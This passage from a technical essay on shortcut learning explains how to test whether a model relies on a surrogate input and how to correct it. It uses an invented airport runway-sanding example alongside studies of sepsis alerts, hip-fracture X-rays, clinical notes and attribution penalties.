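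Language models can be more useful when they search many explanations for a recurring pattern. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. An automated system using language models that can process audio clearly described three of the four, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but five planted sounds are too few to establish a reliable success rate.

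### Writing down the expected signs

The successful readers had clues they could easily compare with what they knew. Readers need no special training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but linking bright bones on an X-ray to a patient's age takes several steps. But knowledge alone was not enough, since the data scientists presumably had no reason to expect incomes to jump at exactly 38.

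Readers who suspect a specific shortcut know what to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the task of coming up with such suspicions for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that should not matter to the task. It writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can check against any text, so researchers can test whether the classifier depends on it.

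Seeing more cases probably helps too, but the evidence is less direct. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the choice of cases mattered, and the audio system worked by searching for repetition. None of these user studies isolated the effect of more time or more cases.

An obvious way to guard against after-the-fact explanations is to write down whether each input should raise or lower the prediction before looking at the plot. An engineer at Oslo Airport who had written that sand should lower the forecast would then have to explain the opposite result. None of these studies tested this. Kaur and colleagues recommend designing tools that make people reason more slowly, but they did not try one. The warning that Adebayo and colleagues gave comes closest, and it may have made people more cautious without making them more discerning.

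A proper test could randomly assign analysts either to record the signs they expect before seeing the plots or to go straight to the plots. Some models would contain a planted surrogate, and others would be sound but include a suppressor variable, like breakfast in the diabetes example, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as discoveries. Some of the surrogates should have plausible signs, like advertising in the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, because analysts would not catch those by comparing the signs with their written expectations.

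## Tests that confirm or refute a suspected shortcut

Suppose an analyst notices that sand raises the forecast of slipperiness. The analyst still has to find out whether the model really depends on the sand column, and whether sand makes runways slippery or just tends to be where the ice is. Tests that use only the model and its existing data are easy to run, but most of them show only whether the model depends on sand. Finding out what sand does to a runway usually takes new measurements or an experiment.

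### Changing the input

The cheapest test is to switch the sand entry for each landing from "no" to "yes", leave the other inputs alone and compare the two forecasts. These are the changes, in percentage points, for four possible models at the invented airport:

| Model | Ice on record | No ice on record |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sand only | +31 | +31 |
| Uses ice, ignores sand | 0 | 0 |
| Uses ice and sand correctly | −20 | 0 |
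| Uses sand and an ice record that misses 40% of icy landings | −20 | +21 |

If the forecast changes for any landing, the model uses the sand column. If it changes for none, the model does not use the column on landings like these, and any conditional SHAP score for sand came from its correlation with ice. Comparing forecasts is better than comparing warnings, because whether a warning changes depends on the threshold, as with the spurious score.

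The analyst should look at each landing as well as the average. For the model with the faulty ice record, the average change of about +19 points hides the fact that the model treats sand as helpful wherever someone has reported ice.

A negative result can mislead if another column records the same action. If the log also lists the tonnes of sand used, the model may rely on that column instead of the yes/no entry, so the analyst should change both together. A positive result does not show why the model uses sand, since the change would be the same +31 points if sand itself made landings slippery.

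### Editing text

Changing one input is harder with text because removing a word can change the correct answer. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) use attributions to choose which word to edit, then check whether the edited text still means the same thing. They tested small language models that classify film reviews, news stories and software issue reports.

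The main method scores each word by masking it and measuring how much the classifier's prediction changes. A larger language model then removes the highest-scoring word or replaces it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". Another model estimates the probability that the original text implies the edited text, and the probability that the edited text implies the original. The edit passes if both probabilities are above 0.08 and the edited text is not much less natural than the original. If the prediction changes after an edit that passes, the method counts this as a failure of the classifier.

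Deleting the highest-scoring word from film reviews changed one classifier's prediction 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed the checks. Without the checks, a reader would have greatly overestimated how fragile the classifier was.

The attributions helped less than the better-written edits. Of the edits written by the language model, 4.63% produced a verified failure when the word was chosen using attributions, compared with 3.91% when it was chosen at random. The paper's headline result, 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods, seems to come mostly from the quality of the edits.

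In one failure, removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic, which is a convincing sign of a shortcut. A second failure is less clear. Removing the word "bug" from an issue report often changed its predicted category even when the report described an error, but a user's choice of the word "bug" is good evidence for the classifier to use. The paper also includes an edit that inserts "albeit terrible" into a favourable review, which could reasonably change a classifier's answer. Such edits were probably a minority, since human judges agreed that the correct label was unchanged for 94.7% of the edits that passed the meaning check.

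This kind of test works better for a news agency's name than for sand. If Oslo's runway reports were free text, deleting "sanded" from a report of an icy runway should change the forecast, because sand affects grip, so the analyst would have to check the direction of the change instead of expecting no change.

### Removing the input and retraining

Ablation takes longer because it requires training a new model without the suspected input. If the new model is much less accurate, that is good evidence that the original used the input, since it could not otherwise have been so accurate. If accuracy drops only slightly, the remaining inputs can replace the missing one, as at Oslo, but the original model may still have used it.

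A small loss in performance after removing a variable is easy to misread, as a study of cell manufacturing illustrates. In *Identifying key bioprocess variables using explainable machine learning to enhance culture efficiency*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled 203 batches of umbilical cord stem cells. One model predicted whether at least 99% of the cells in a batch would be alive after processing. The operator's identity ranked fifth by SHAP, but removing it lowered the AUROC by only 0.02. The researchers concluded that operator identity was not the model's main driver and called it a surrogate marker for differences in how people carry out the process, such as timing and choice of growth medium.

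That explanation is plausible, but the ablation hardly supports it. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the model's AUROC was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.63). This is little better than chance, so removing an input could barely lower the model's performance. On 40 held-out batches the AUROC was 0.72, but the interval ran from 0.58 to 0.89, so a difference of 0.02 would mean little there too.

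The same data show why analysts should also remove inputs in groups. Of the batches grown with fetal bovine serum, 73% met the viability threshold, compared with 41% of the others. One of the trypsin columns has the same counts, so it and the serum column probably record the same change of recipe. In that case, removing only one of them would not lower the model's performance, even if the model relied heavily on the recipe.

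Yang and Zhao (2026) compared removing single inputs with removing groups of them in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*. Their model used 24 inputs and was 99% accurate in cross-validation. The effect of removing any single input was indistinguishable from the variation between test sets. Even removing both creatinine and urea, two standard measures of kidney function, lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But accuracy fell to 89% when they removed the kidney-function, urine and blood-cell measurements together. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first, while ablation ranked the specific gravity of urine first.

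They also tried models that received only a list of which entries were missing from each patient's record. These had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88, because patients with kidney disease were missing 3.6 entries on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. Fitting a model on the suspicious information alone is an easy way to find out how much that information could contribute, but it does not show that the original model used it.

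*Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* uses ablation to address the concern that mechanical ventilation and drugs for low blood pressure may be consequences of the illness its model predicts. The model performed well without them. This is a good reason to leave them out, but it doesn't show that a model given these inputs ignores them.

In the airport case, the analyst should remove the sand column together with any other column that could reveal sanding, such as the crew's dispatch times. If accuracy falls only when the analyst removes the whole group, the columns were substitutes for each other.

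### Shuffling the input

Permutation is a way to test the original model without retraining it. The analyst shuffles the sand column among landings and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling keeps the overall share of sanded runways the same but breaks the column's link with everything else. Conditional permutation shuffles the column only among landings whose other inputs match.

To compare these with ablation, suppose one version of the airport's log has a second column that always agrees with the sand column, and the model happens to use only the original column. The increases in mean squared error are:

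| Model | Remove sand and retrain | Permutation | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand is the only input | 0.0114 | 0.0228 | 0.0228 |
| Sand and its duplicate, uses sand only | 0 | 0.0228 | 0 |
| Uses ice and sand correctly | 0.0004 | 0.0032 | 0.0007 |

Only ordinary permutation shows that the model with the duplicate column depends on sand. A model retrained without sand uses the duplicate instead, and conditional permutation leaves the sand values unchanged because landings with the same duplicate entry also have the same sand entry. Molnar and colleagues explain that an input has conditional importance only if the model uses it and it adds information that the other inputs lack. A conditional importance of zero therefore cannot rule out a suspected shortcut.

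Ordinary permutation has the opposite fault for the model that uses both inputs correctly. Shuffling the sand input marks most icy runways as unsanded, which is rare in the real data, so sand gets over four times as much importance as it does under conditional permutation. Molnar and colleagues suggest shuffling related inputs as a group, which preserves the relationships within the group. They also warn against testing many inputs without correcting for the number of tests. With 50 useless inputs and the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look important is 92%.

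Neither kind of permutation shows the direction of an input's effect. Shuffling the sand column can worsen the predictions of both a model that correctly treats sand as helpful and one that treats it as a warning.

### Measuring the hidden cause

If sand is a surrogate for ice, its association with slippery landings should disappear or reverse when the analyst compares landings with the same amount of ice. At the invented airport, it reverses on ice (50% slippery with sand, 70% without) and disappears elsewhere. The average difference, weighted by how common each condition $u$ is, comes to

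$$\sum_u P(u)\,\bigl[P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{sand},u)-P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{no sand},u)\bigr] = 0.1(-20)+0.9(0)=-2$$

percentage points. The comparison that ignores ice gave +31 points. This is strong evidence for the surrogate explanation, and unlike the tests above it concerns the runway as well as the model. If sanded landings were still much more slippery at the same level of ice, sand might do harm, or it might stand in for another cause that nobody has measured.

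Poor measurements can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion. When the invented inspector missed 40% of the icy landings, sand still looked harmful on runways with no reported ice, so an analyst who trusted that record would wrongly reject the surrogate explanation. A record can also be too coarse. If crews leave only the thinnest ice unsanded, a yes/no record of ice will make sand look less helpful than it is.

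The timing of the measurement also matters. If an inspector measures grip after the crew has sanded, the reading partly reflects the effect of the sand. Comparing landings with the same grip would then hide the benefit of sanding.

The comparison also needs enough unsanded icy landings, and the airport has only 100 among its 10,000 landings. Of those 100, 70% were slippery, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A random sample of 1,000 landings would include only about ten unsanded icy ones. Sending inspectors out on freezing nights would be cheaper than having them record ice all winter.

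### Rebalancing the test set

When nobody can measure the hidden cause directly, the analyst can choose test cases so that the suspicious variable no longer predicts the outcome. For the sand model, this means choosing non-slippery landings so that sand is as common among them as among the slippery ones. The model's AUROC then falls from 0.78 to 0.5 because it had no other useful predictor.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested for shortcuts in hip fracture prediction, using 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the X-ray alone, models could identify which of two common scanners had taken it (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). A model given only such facts about the hospital's process predicted fractures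 better (AUROC 0.89) than the image model (AUROC 0.78).

To find out whether the image model was detecting fractures, the researchers kept the 207 test X-rays with fractures and matched each with the most similar one without a fracture. They made the matching stricter in steps:

| What the matched X-rays have in common | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and falls | 0.67 |
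| Patient variables and hospital process | 0.52 |

The final result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than chance. An analyst who had balanced only age and sex would have concluded the model was sound.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched X-rays. An unchanged score like this counts as a refutation, although the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on. Gale and colleagues had cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk whole X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each to ten numbers before predicting, which may have removed most of the visible signs of a fracture. Their result is convincing for their own model, but it does not show that fracture detectors in general rely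 on the scanner.

A partial fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. On the same balanced test as the sand model, the AUROC of the airport's correct model of ice and sand falls from 0.85 to 0.72, even though the model has learned nothing false about sand. This happens because balancing sand also makes ice more common among the non-slippery landings, which makes them harder to distinguish from the slippery ones. The fall to 0.67 in the hip study could similarly include some loss of legitimate information. A fall all the way to chance is much harder to explain this way, because a model that could detect the fracture would still score above chance.

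### Scoring only early predictions

If the suspicious input records an operational action, the analyst can score only predictions made before anyone acted. Before the crews go out, the sand entry is "no" for every landing, so the sand-only model forecasts 2.8% for all of them and its AUROC falls to 0.5. The model that uses ice and sand correctly keeps an AUROC of 0.85 because it still has the ice data. Its forecasts for icy runways would be too high if crews then sanded them, but its ranking of the landings would still hold.

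In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) applied this test to a widely used hospital alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The alert, made by the software company Epic, updates its score every 20 minutes and uses antibiotics as one of its inputs. The researchers studied 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

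They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders:

| Predictions counted | AUROC, Epic | AUROC, comparison model | Sepsis cases Epic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | not reported | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any order | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% |

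Whatever the reason for the decline, the alert was of no use for finding patients whom clinicians had not yet noticed. Whether the alert relied on clinicians' orders is less certain, because early predictions are also based on less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians first acted and 79 when the patients met the criteria.

The comparison model helps separate these explanations because it used no orders. It lost 0.09, while the Epic model lost 0.15. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's loss came from having to predict earlier, and the rest may have come from its use of clinicians' actions. Kamran and colleagues also compared patients with similar amounts of data and found that the Epic model still did worse before treatment, which suggests that it relied partly on those actions.

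How a study combines a patient's many predictions can matter even more than the cut-off. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the second version of the alert had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Kamran and colleagues also used the highest score. A shorter period gives a patient fewer chances of a high score, which may in itself lower a model's AUROC. This might help to explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. Running a comparison model through the same procedure is therefore worthwhile.

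*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 before the first lactate order. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that performance before clinicians recognised sepsis did not degrade significantly. The drop could mean that the model relies on clinicians' suspicion, but its AUROC was also 0.75 among all patients admitted through the emergency department, with no exclusion for lactate orders. Those patients are more alike than hospital patients in general, so they are harder to rank. If the lactate exclusion also left a group of patients who were more alike, it could have lowered the AUROC even if the model used no shortcut.

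### Trying other sites, periods and rules

The most direct test of a shortcut is to use the model where the suspected link no longer holds. When the invented airport starts sanding 90% of the time whatever the weather, the sand model's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.49, while the model that correctly uses ice and sand stays at 0.85. An analyst can look for such a change in old records, such as a winter when the airport rewrote its sanding rules or ran short of sand, and compare the forecasts before and after.

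As with chest drains, a new site helps test for a shortcut only if people there behave differently. The second version of the sepsis alert had similar AUROCs at academic, community and small rural hospitals (0.88, 0.90 and 0.89), and its performance did not drift from week to week. But all the hospitals belonged to the health system that had supplied the training data, and the study lasted less than six months. The stable scores are reassuring about routine use there, but they are weak evidence about whether the model relies on clinicians' test orders if clinicians throughout the system order tests for similar reasons.

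Accuracy can fall at a new site for reasons other than a shortcut, so the analyst should also test a model there that doesn't use the suspicious input. If the accuracy of both models falls by the same amount, the input is probably not responsible.

### When only an experiment will do

Tests of a model can all agree and still leave the explanation open. Switching, removing or shuffling the sand variable would give the same results at the two airports with identical records. Distinguishing the airports would require a reliable record of ice or a past change in the sanding rules.

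An experiment could test whether sand itself makes the surface slippery or is only a surrogate for ice. On a closed taxiway, crews could sand randomly chosen strips, some icy and some bare, and measure the grip on every strip before and after. Because the strips are chosen at random, sand no longer indicates ice. If sand improves the grip on ice and leaves bare strips unchanged, it is a surrogate in the model. If it makes bare strips slippery, the airport has a reason to change its practice. Pilots at Oslo may also brake harder when a runway report mentions sand, but testing that would require data on how they respond to the reports.

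The table applies to other suspicious inputs as well as sand.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Switching the input and any linked columns never changes the forecast | The model does not rely on it for these cases, and its attribution probably came from correlation |
| Switching changes the forecast, but removing the input and retraining costs little | The model relies on the input, but other inputs can replace it |
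| Permutation raises the error, but conditional permutation does not | The model relies on information that other inputs also carry |
| The association disappears or reverses among cases with the same, well-measured hidden cause | The input is a surrogate |
| The association persists among such cases | The input may have a real effect, or stand in for another hidden cause; an experiment can decide |
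| Accuracy falls to chance on a balanced test set | The model had little to go on except the balanced variables and whatever goes with them |
| Accuracy falls partway on a balanced test set | Unclear, because a sound model can lose accuracy too |
| Accuracy falls before anyone acts, and by more than in a comparison model without the actions | The model probably relies on people's suspicions |
| Accuracy falls after a policy shift, but not in a model without the input | The input is a shortcut under the new policy |
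| The model uses the input, nobody has measured the suspected cause well, and practice has never changed | The data cannot separate a surrogate from a real effect; only a new measurement or an experiment can |

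## Correcting the model and what it costs

Suppose the tests show that the airport's model relies on the sand column and that sand stands in for ice. The airport could delete the column, start recording ice, alter the fitted model by hand, or retrain it with a penalty for using sand. It could also ask a different question, such as how slippery the runway would be for a landing if nobody sanded it.

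### Dropping the input or recording the cause

Deleting the sand column is easy, but it leaves the sand-only model with a flat forecast of 7%. Recording ice takes longer and works better. These are the mean squared errors of four models fitted under the old sanding practice:

| Model | Same practice | Crews sand 90% of runways in any weather | No sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand only | 0.054 | 0.132 | 0.084 |
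| No inputs | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Ice only | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| Ice and sand | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

As before, the flat forecast beats the sand-only model only once practice changes. Both models that include ice do better than the flat forecast and the sand-only model under every practice. The model with both inputs can safely keep the sand column because it has learned sand's actual effect. This requires a better record of ice than the invented inspector's, which missed 40% of the icy landings.

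Deletion can also fail because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the networks wrongly recommended jail for 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the networks barely changed these figures, to 44% and 23%, because the two groups also differed in other ways, such as age. When the researchers instead trained the networks to give race more weight, so that they could learn how the other inputs differed by race, the error rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy.

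### Who loses when an input goes

Removing an input can reduce accuracy even if it contains nothing that the other inputs lack. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with a model that has more inputs than training cases. Suppose the outcome and a spurious feature depend on two inputs:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

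The only training case has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this case, and the fitting method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, it gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each. Since $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, the effective weight on $z_2$ is then $\alpha$, although $z_2$ never varied in training. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so the model with $s$ predicts better whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4.

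Removing $s$ can improve predictions for some groups and worsen them for others. Suppose we add a third input, $z_3$, whose correct weight is also 2, and let $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The model with $s$ now has the correct weight for $z_2$ but a weight of −2 for $z_3$. Removing $s$ sets both weights to zero, which makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in $z_2$ and better for people who differ mainly in $z_3$.

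Removing one spurious feature may also make the model rely more on another. If $z_1$ and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training case, the fitting method gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing one of the spurious features raises the weight on the other to 1. Khani and Liang found that removing hair colour made a model trained on celebrity photographs more sensitive to earrings. Across their experiments, removing a spurious feature lowered average accuracy, and the changes for particular groups ranged from a 30% gain to a 7% loss.

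These results do not justify keeping the feature as it is, because changing its value at test time substantially reduced the accuracy of the models that used it. Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy by using the full model to label extra unlabelled data, then training a model that was robust to changes in the spurious feature.

Their theory assumes that the spurious feature is redundant. A surrogate for an unrecorded cause adds information that the other features lack, so removing it harms predictions more directly. When the airport removes the sand variable from its model, the predicted risk for a landing on sanded ice falls from 34% to 7%, although the true risk is 50%. The predicted risk for unsanded ice rises from 2.8% to 7%, slightly closer to the true 70%.

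### Masking the word "discharge"

In a text model, the suspicious inputs are words. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. They had records of 1,956 stays at one academic hospital, 438 of which ended the day after surgery.

They trained a medical language model on the clinical notes and used SHAP to score the words. "Discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about leaving soon were among the highest-scoring. When staff write that a patient will probably go home tomorrow, they are recording what they already expect.

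The researchers replaced the flagged words in the training notes with a neutral marker and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged:

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges caught | 68% | 57% |
| Discharge predictions that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Mean squared error | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model misses 11 more than the original and wrongly predicts discharge about 29 times, down from 43. Its probabilities are probably better calibrated, since its squared error is lower even though it ranks patients slightly less well.

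Attribution contributed less to this correction than the paper's title suggests. The researchers masked a word only if it had a high SHAP value and was on a list of discharge terms they had written beforehand. SHAP could therefore remove words from the list but not add unexpected ones. They did not compare the results with those from masking the whole list, and they acknowledge that they did not try masking random words.

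Masking also leaves many cues in place. The paper's example is a note that a patient will likely go home tomorrow if pain is controlled. The procedure masks "tomorrow" but leaves "home", so the meaning is still easy to guess.

The marker may even have become a new shortcut, a risk Cho and colleagues mention. If markers were more common in the training notes of patients about to leave, the model could have learned to associate markers with discharge. The test notes contained no markers, so such a model would predict discharge less often. The researchers attribute the model's caution to reduced reliance on discharge words, but this shortcut would look the same.

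A more basic problem is that the researchers selected notes by discharge date, so nobody could apply their rule to a new patient, whose discharge date is still unknown. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept notes from the day of surgery, which was the day before discharge. For everyone else, they excluded notes written on or after the day before discharge. Only the next-day group therefore keeps the notes most likely to mention going home.

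The paper also describes the inputs as notes from the day of surgery only. If that was true for all patients, the exclusion removed nothing and the selection was fair. Otherwise, the selection helped create the shortcut, and the test notes had the same flaw.

A model did better when it used structured data, such as procedure codes and demographics, instead of notes. It had an AUROC of 0.95 and a squared error of 0.042. If the codes were available by the end of the day of surgery, the hospital would be better off dropping the notes than masking them.

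### Redrawing a curve

With an additive model, someone can correct the effect of one input without retraining. In Caruana and colleagues' model, asthma looked protective because of the care that patients with asthma received. They suggest that a doctor could set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one leaves the average risk score unchanged.

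The doctor still has to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, and the hospital's records are little help. Setting the curve to zero is also a substantive choice, because it treats asthma as having no effect on risk. Either edit would make the model less accurate for an insurer's purposes.

Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model can bring the error back through other inputs. In a linear model with two inputs, deleting the first changes the weight of the second from $\beta_2$ to

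$$\tilde\beta_2 = \beta_2 + \delta\beta_1,$$

where $\beta_1$ is the weight of the deleted input and $\delta$ is how much that input rises, on average, when the other rises by one. The pneumonia data also record wheezing. Suppose that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 10% of the others, so $\delta$ is 0.5. If asthma had a weight of −0.4, deleting it would change the weight of wheezing by −0.2. Wheezing would then look safer than before, and the model would still underestimate the risk of many patients with asthma.

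This is why Caruana advises keeping such variables in the data and editing what the model has learned from them. But editing one curve may not remove the whole error. If some patients' asthma is missing from the records, their good care may have lowered the curve for wheezing. The curve for chronic lung disease and any term that combines asthma with another input may need similar corrections.

Researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project also considered repairing its neural networks by retraining them without the patients who had asthma, or by recording all those patients as deaths to reflect the care they needed. Caruana and colleagues point out that the second option would confuse needing care with dying.

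### Penalising the attribution

A neural network has no separate curve to redraw, but its developers can discourage it from using an input while they train it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding an attribution penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

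The first term penalises wrong answers. It is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for that case.

The second term penalises reliance on forbidden inputs. Someone sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if input $d$ should not matter in case $n$, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if that input, $x_{nd}$, changed slightly. Squaring it penalises changes in either direction. The third term keeps the model's weights, $\theta_i$, small, as in ordinary training.

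Suppose the airport fits a logistic regression with sand as its only input. If $w$ is the weight on sand and $p$ is the forecast, the derivative is $(1-2p)w$. The unpenalised model has a weight of 2.9, so the squared derivative is about 0.9 for a sanded landing and 7.4 for an unsanded one. Increasing $\lambda_1$ moves $w towards zero and the forecast towards 7% for every landing, as if the airport had deleted the column. If ice were also an input, the penalty would push the model towards using ice instead. But because it penalises every use of sand, it would also make the model less likely to learn that sand helps on icy runways.

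Choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, fails here because those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, missing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger $\lambda_1$ reduced accuracy to chance.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in testing. Penalising the network for relying on the square raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as that of a network trained on digits without squares.

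The method requires someone to mark the inputs the model should not use. On a set of small coloured pictures that either of two rules could classify, about 1,000 marked examples were enough to switch the model from one rule to the other. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough.

When nobody knows which inputs a model should ignore, Ross and colleagues train a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then chooses among them. On the digits, the second model no longer relied on the squares, but later models sometimes used them again.

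Rieger and colleagues penalise a different attribution, called contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and the rest. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \bigl|\beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\bigr|,$$

where $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the contribution of group $S$ in case $i$ and $t_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the developer wants, usually zero. Because the method scores whole groups, a developer can penalise single pixels while allowing the network to use shapes made of many pixels. It also uses less memory than penalising gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes a practical limit, which is that contextual decomposition needs its own rules for each type of layer and may not work for some networks.

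Rieger and colleagues compared the two penalties on the grey squares and on digits whose colour indicated the answer in training but misled the network in testing. The test accuracies were:

| Shortcut | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Contextual decomposition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |

Both penalties worked when the shortcut was in a corner, away from the digit, but neither worked well when colour and shape shared the same pixels. Contextual decomposition still did better than random guessing, which would be 10% accurate. Sand is more like the coloured digits because it is closely related to the weather that the model should use.

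The researchers also ran tests on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. On test images without patches, the contextual decomposition penalty raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of the training data raised it to 0.88, so the penalty added little. The gradient penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.75, but memory limits prevented the researchers from tuning that method properly.

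### Removing a direction inside the network

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, correct the network's internal values instead. As TCAV does for a concept, they find a direction $v$, of length 1, in those values that separates images with an artefact, such as a watermark, from images without it. Their quicker method inserts a step that changes each set of internal values $a$ to

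$$h(a) = a - \bigl[v^\top(a-z)\bigr]v,$$

where $z$ is the average for clean images. The bracket measures how far the image differs from a clean one along $v$, and the formula removes that difference. It needs no retraining, but it assumes that the network represents nothing useful along the same direction.

A later comparison shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, planted a pattern in one class of images. The original network was 94% accurate on images of that class without the pattern and 100% accurate on those with it. After they applied the formula, the network's accuracy fell to 17% on both. Measuring only the gap between the two sets would have made this look like a success. The formula was a rival to the researchers' own method, so someone else might have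 tuned it better.

Anders and colleagues' slower method adds the artefact, or its direction, to training examples from every class and continues training, so that the artefact no longer identifies one class. On digits with a planted colour, the worst networks were 10% accurate when every test digit had that colour. After correction, all the networks were about 99% accurate, almost as accurate as on normal test digits. On photographs, the method greatly improved accuracy when a jigsaw pattern covered every image, but adding a garbage-truck watermark to the training images made hardly any difference. The method also failed to remove a coloured pattern from pictures of ocarinas, probably because the direction did not represent the pattern well.

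Some of these tests added the same direction $v$ to the network's internal values and checked whether accuracy fell. Stable accuracy shows that the network ignores $v$, but $v$ may not represent the artefact. Anders and colleagues recognised this and also inspected heat maps.

Yang and colleagues use attributions to decide which layer to change. They start with an image that contains an artefact and a copy with the artefact removed. They measure how much each layer contributes to the difference between the two predictions, and how much of that contribution an edit could alter. They adjust the weights in the chosen layer so that the image with the artefact produces nearly the same output as the clean copy. They repeat this until the predictions are close enough or accuracy has fallen too far.

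The original model was 87.5% accurate on photographs of skin lesions with coloured patches and 61.5% accurate on those without. After correction with ten cleaned images, its accuracy was 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without. The correction removed nearly all of the advantage from the patches but did not make the model better at recognising lesions.

The method requires a clean copy with the same correct answer as the original. Painting over a coloured patch doesn't change the correct diagnosis. But changing "sanded" to "unsanded" for an icy runway should raise the forecast from 50% to 70%, so making the two forecasts match would teach the model that sand has no effect.

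### When the heat map improves but the model does not

After any of these corrections, a new attribution plot that no longer shows the shortcut is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone if training rewarded the model for producing such a plot. The model can lower an input's attribution score without relying less on that input.

The sand model gives a simple example. Let $s$ be 0 for an unsanded runway and 1 for a sanded one, and let the forecast be

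$$f(s) = 0.028 + 0.312\,(3s^2 - 2s^3).$$

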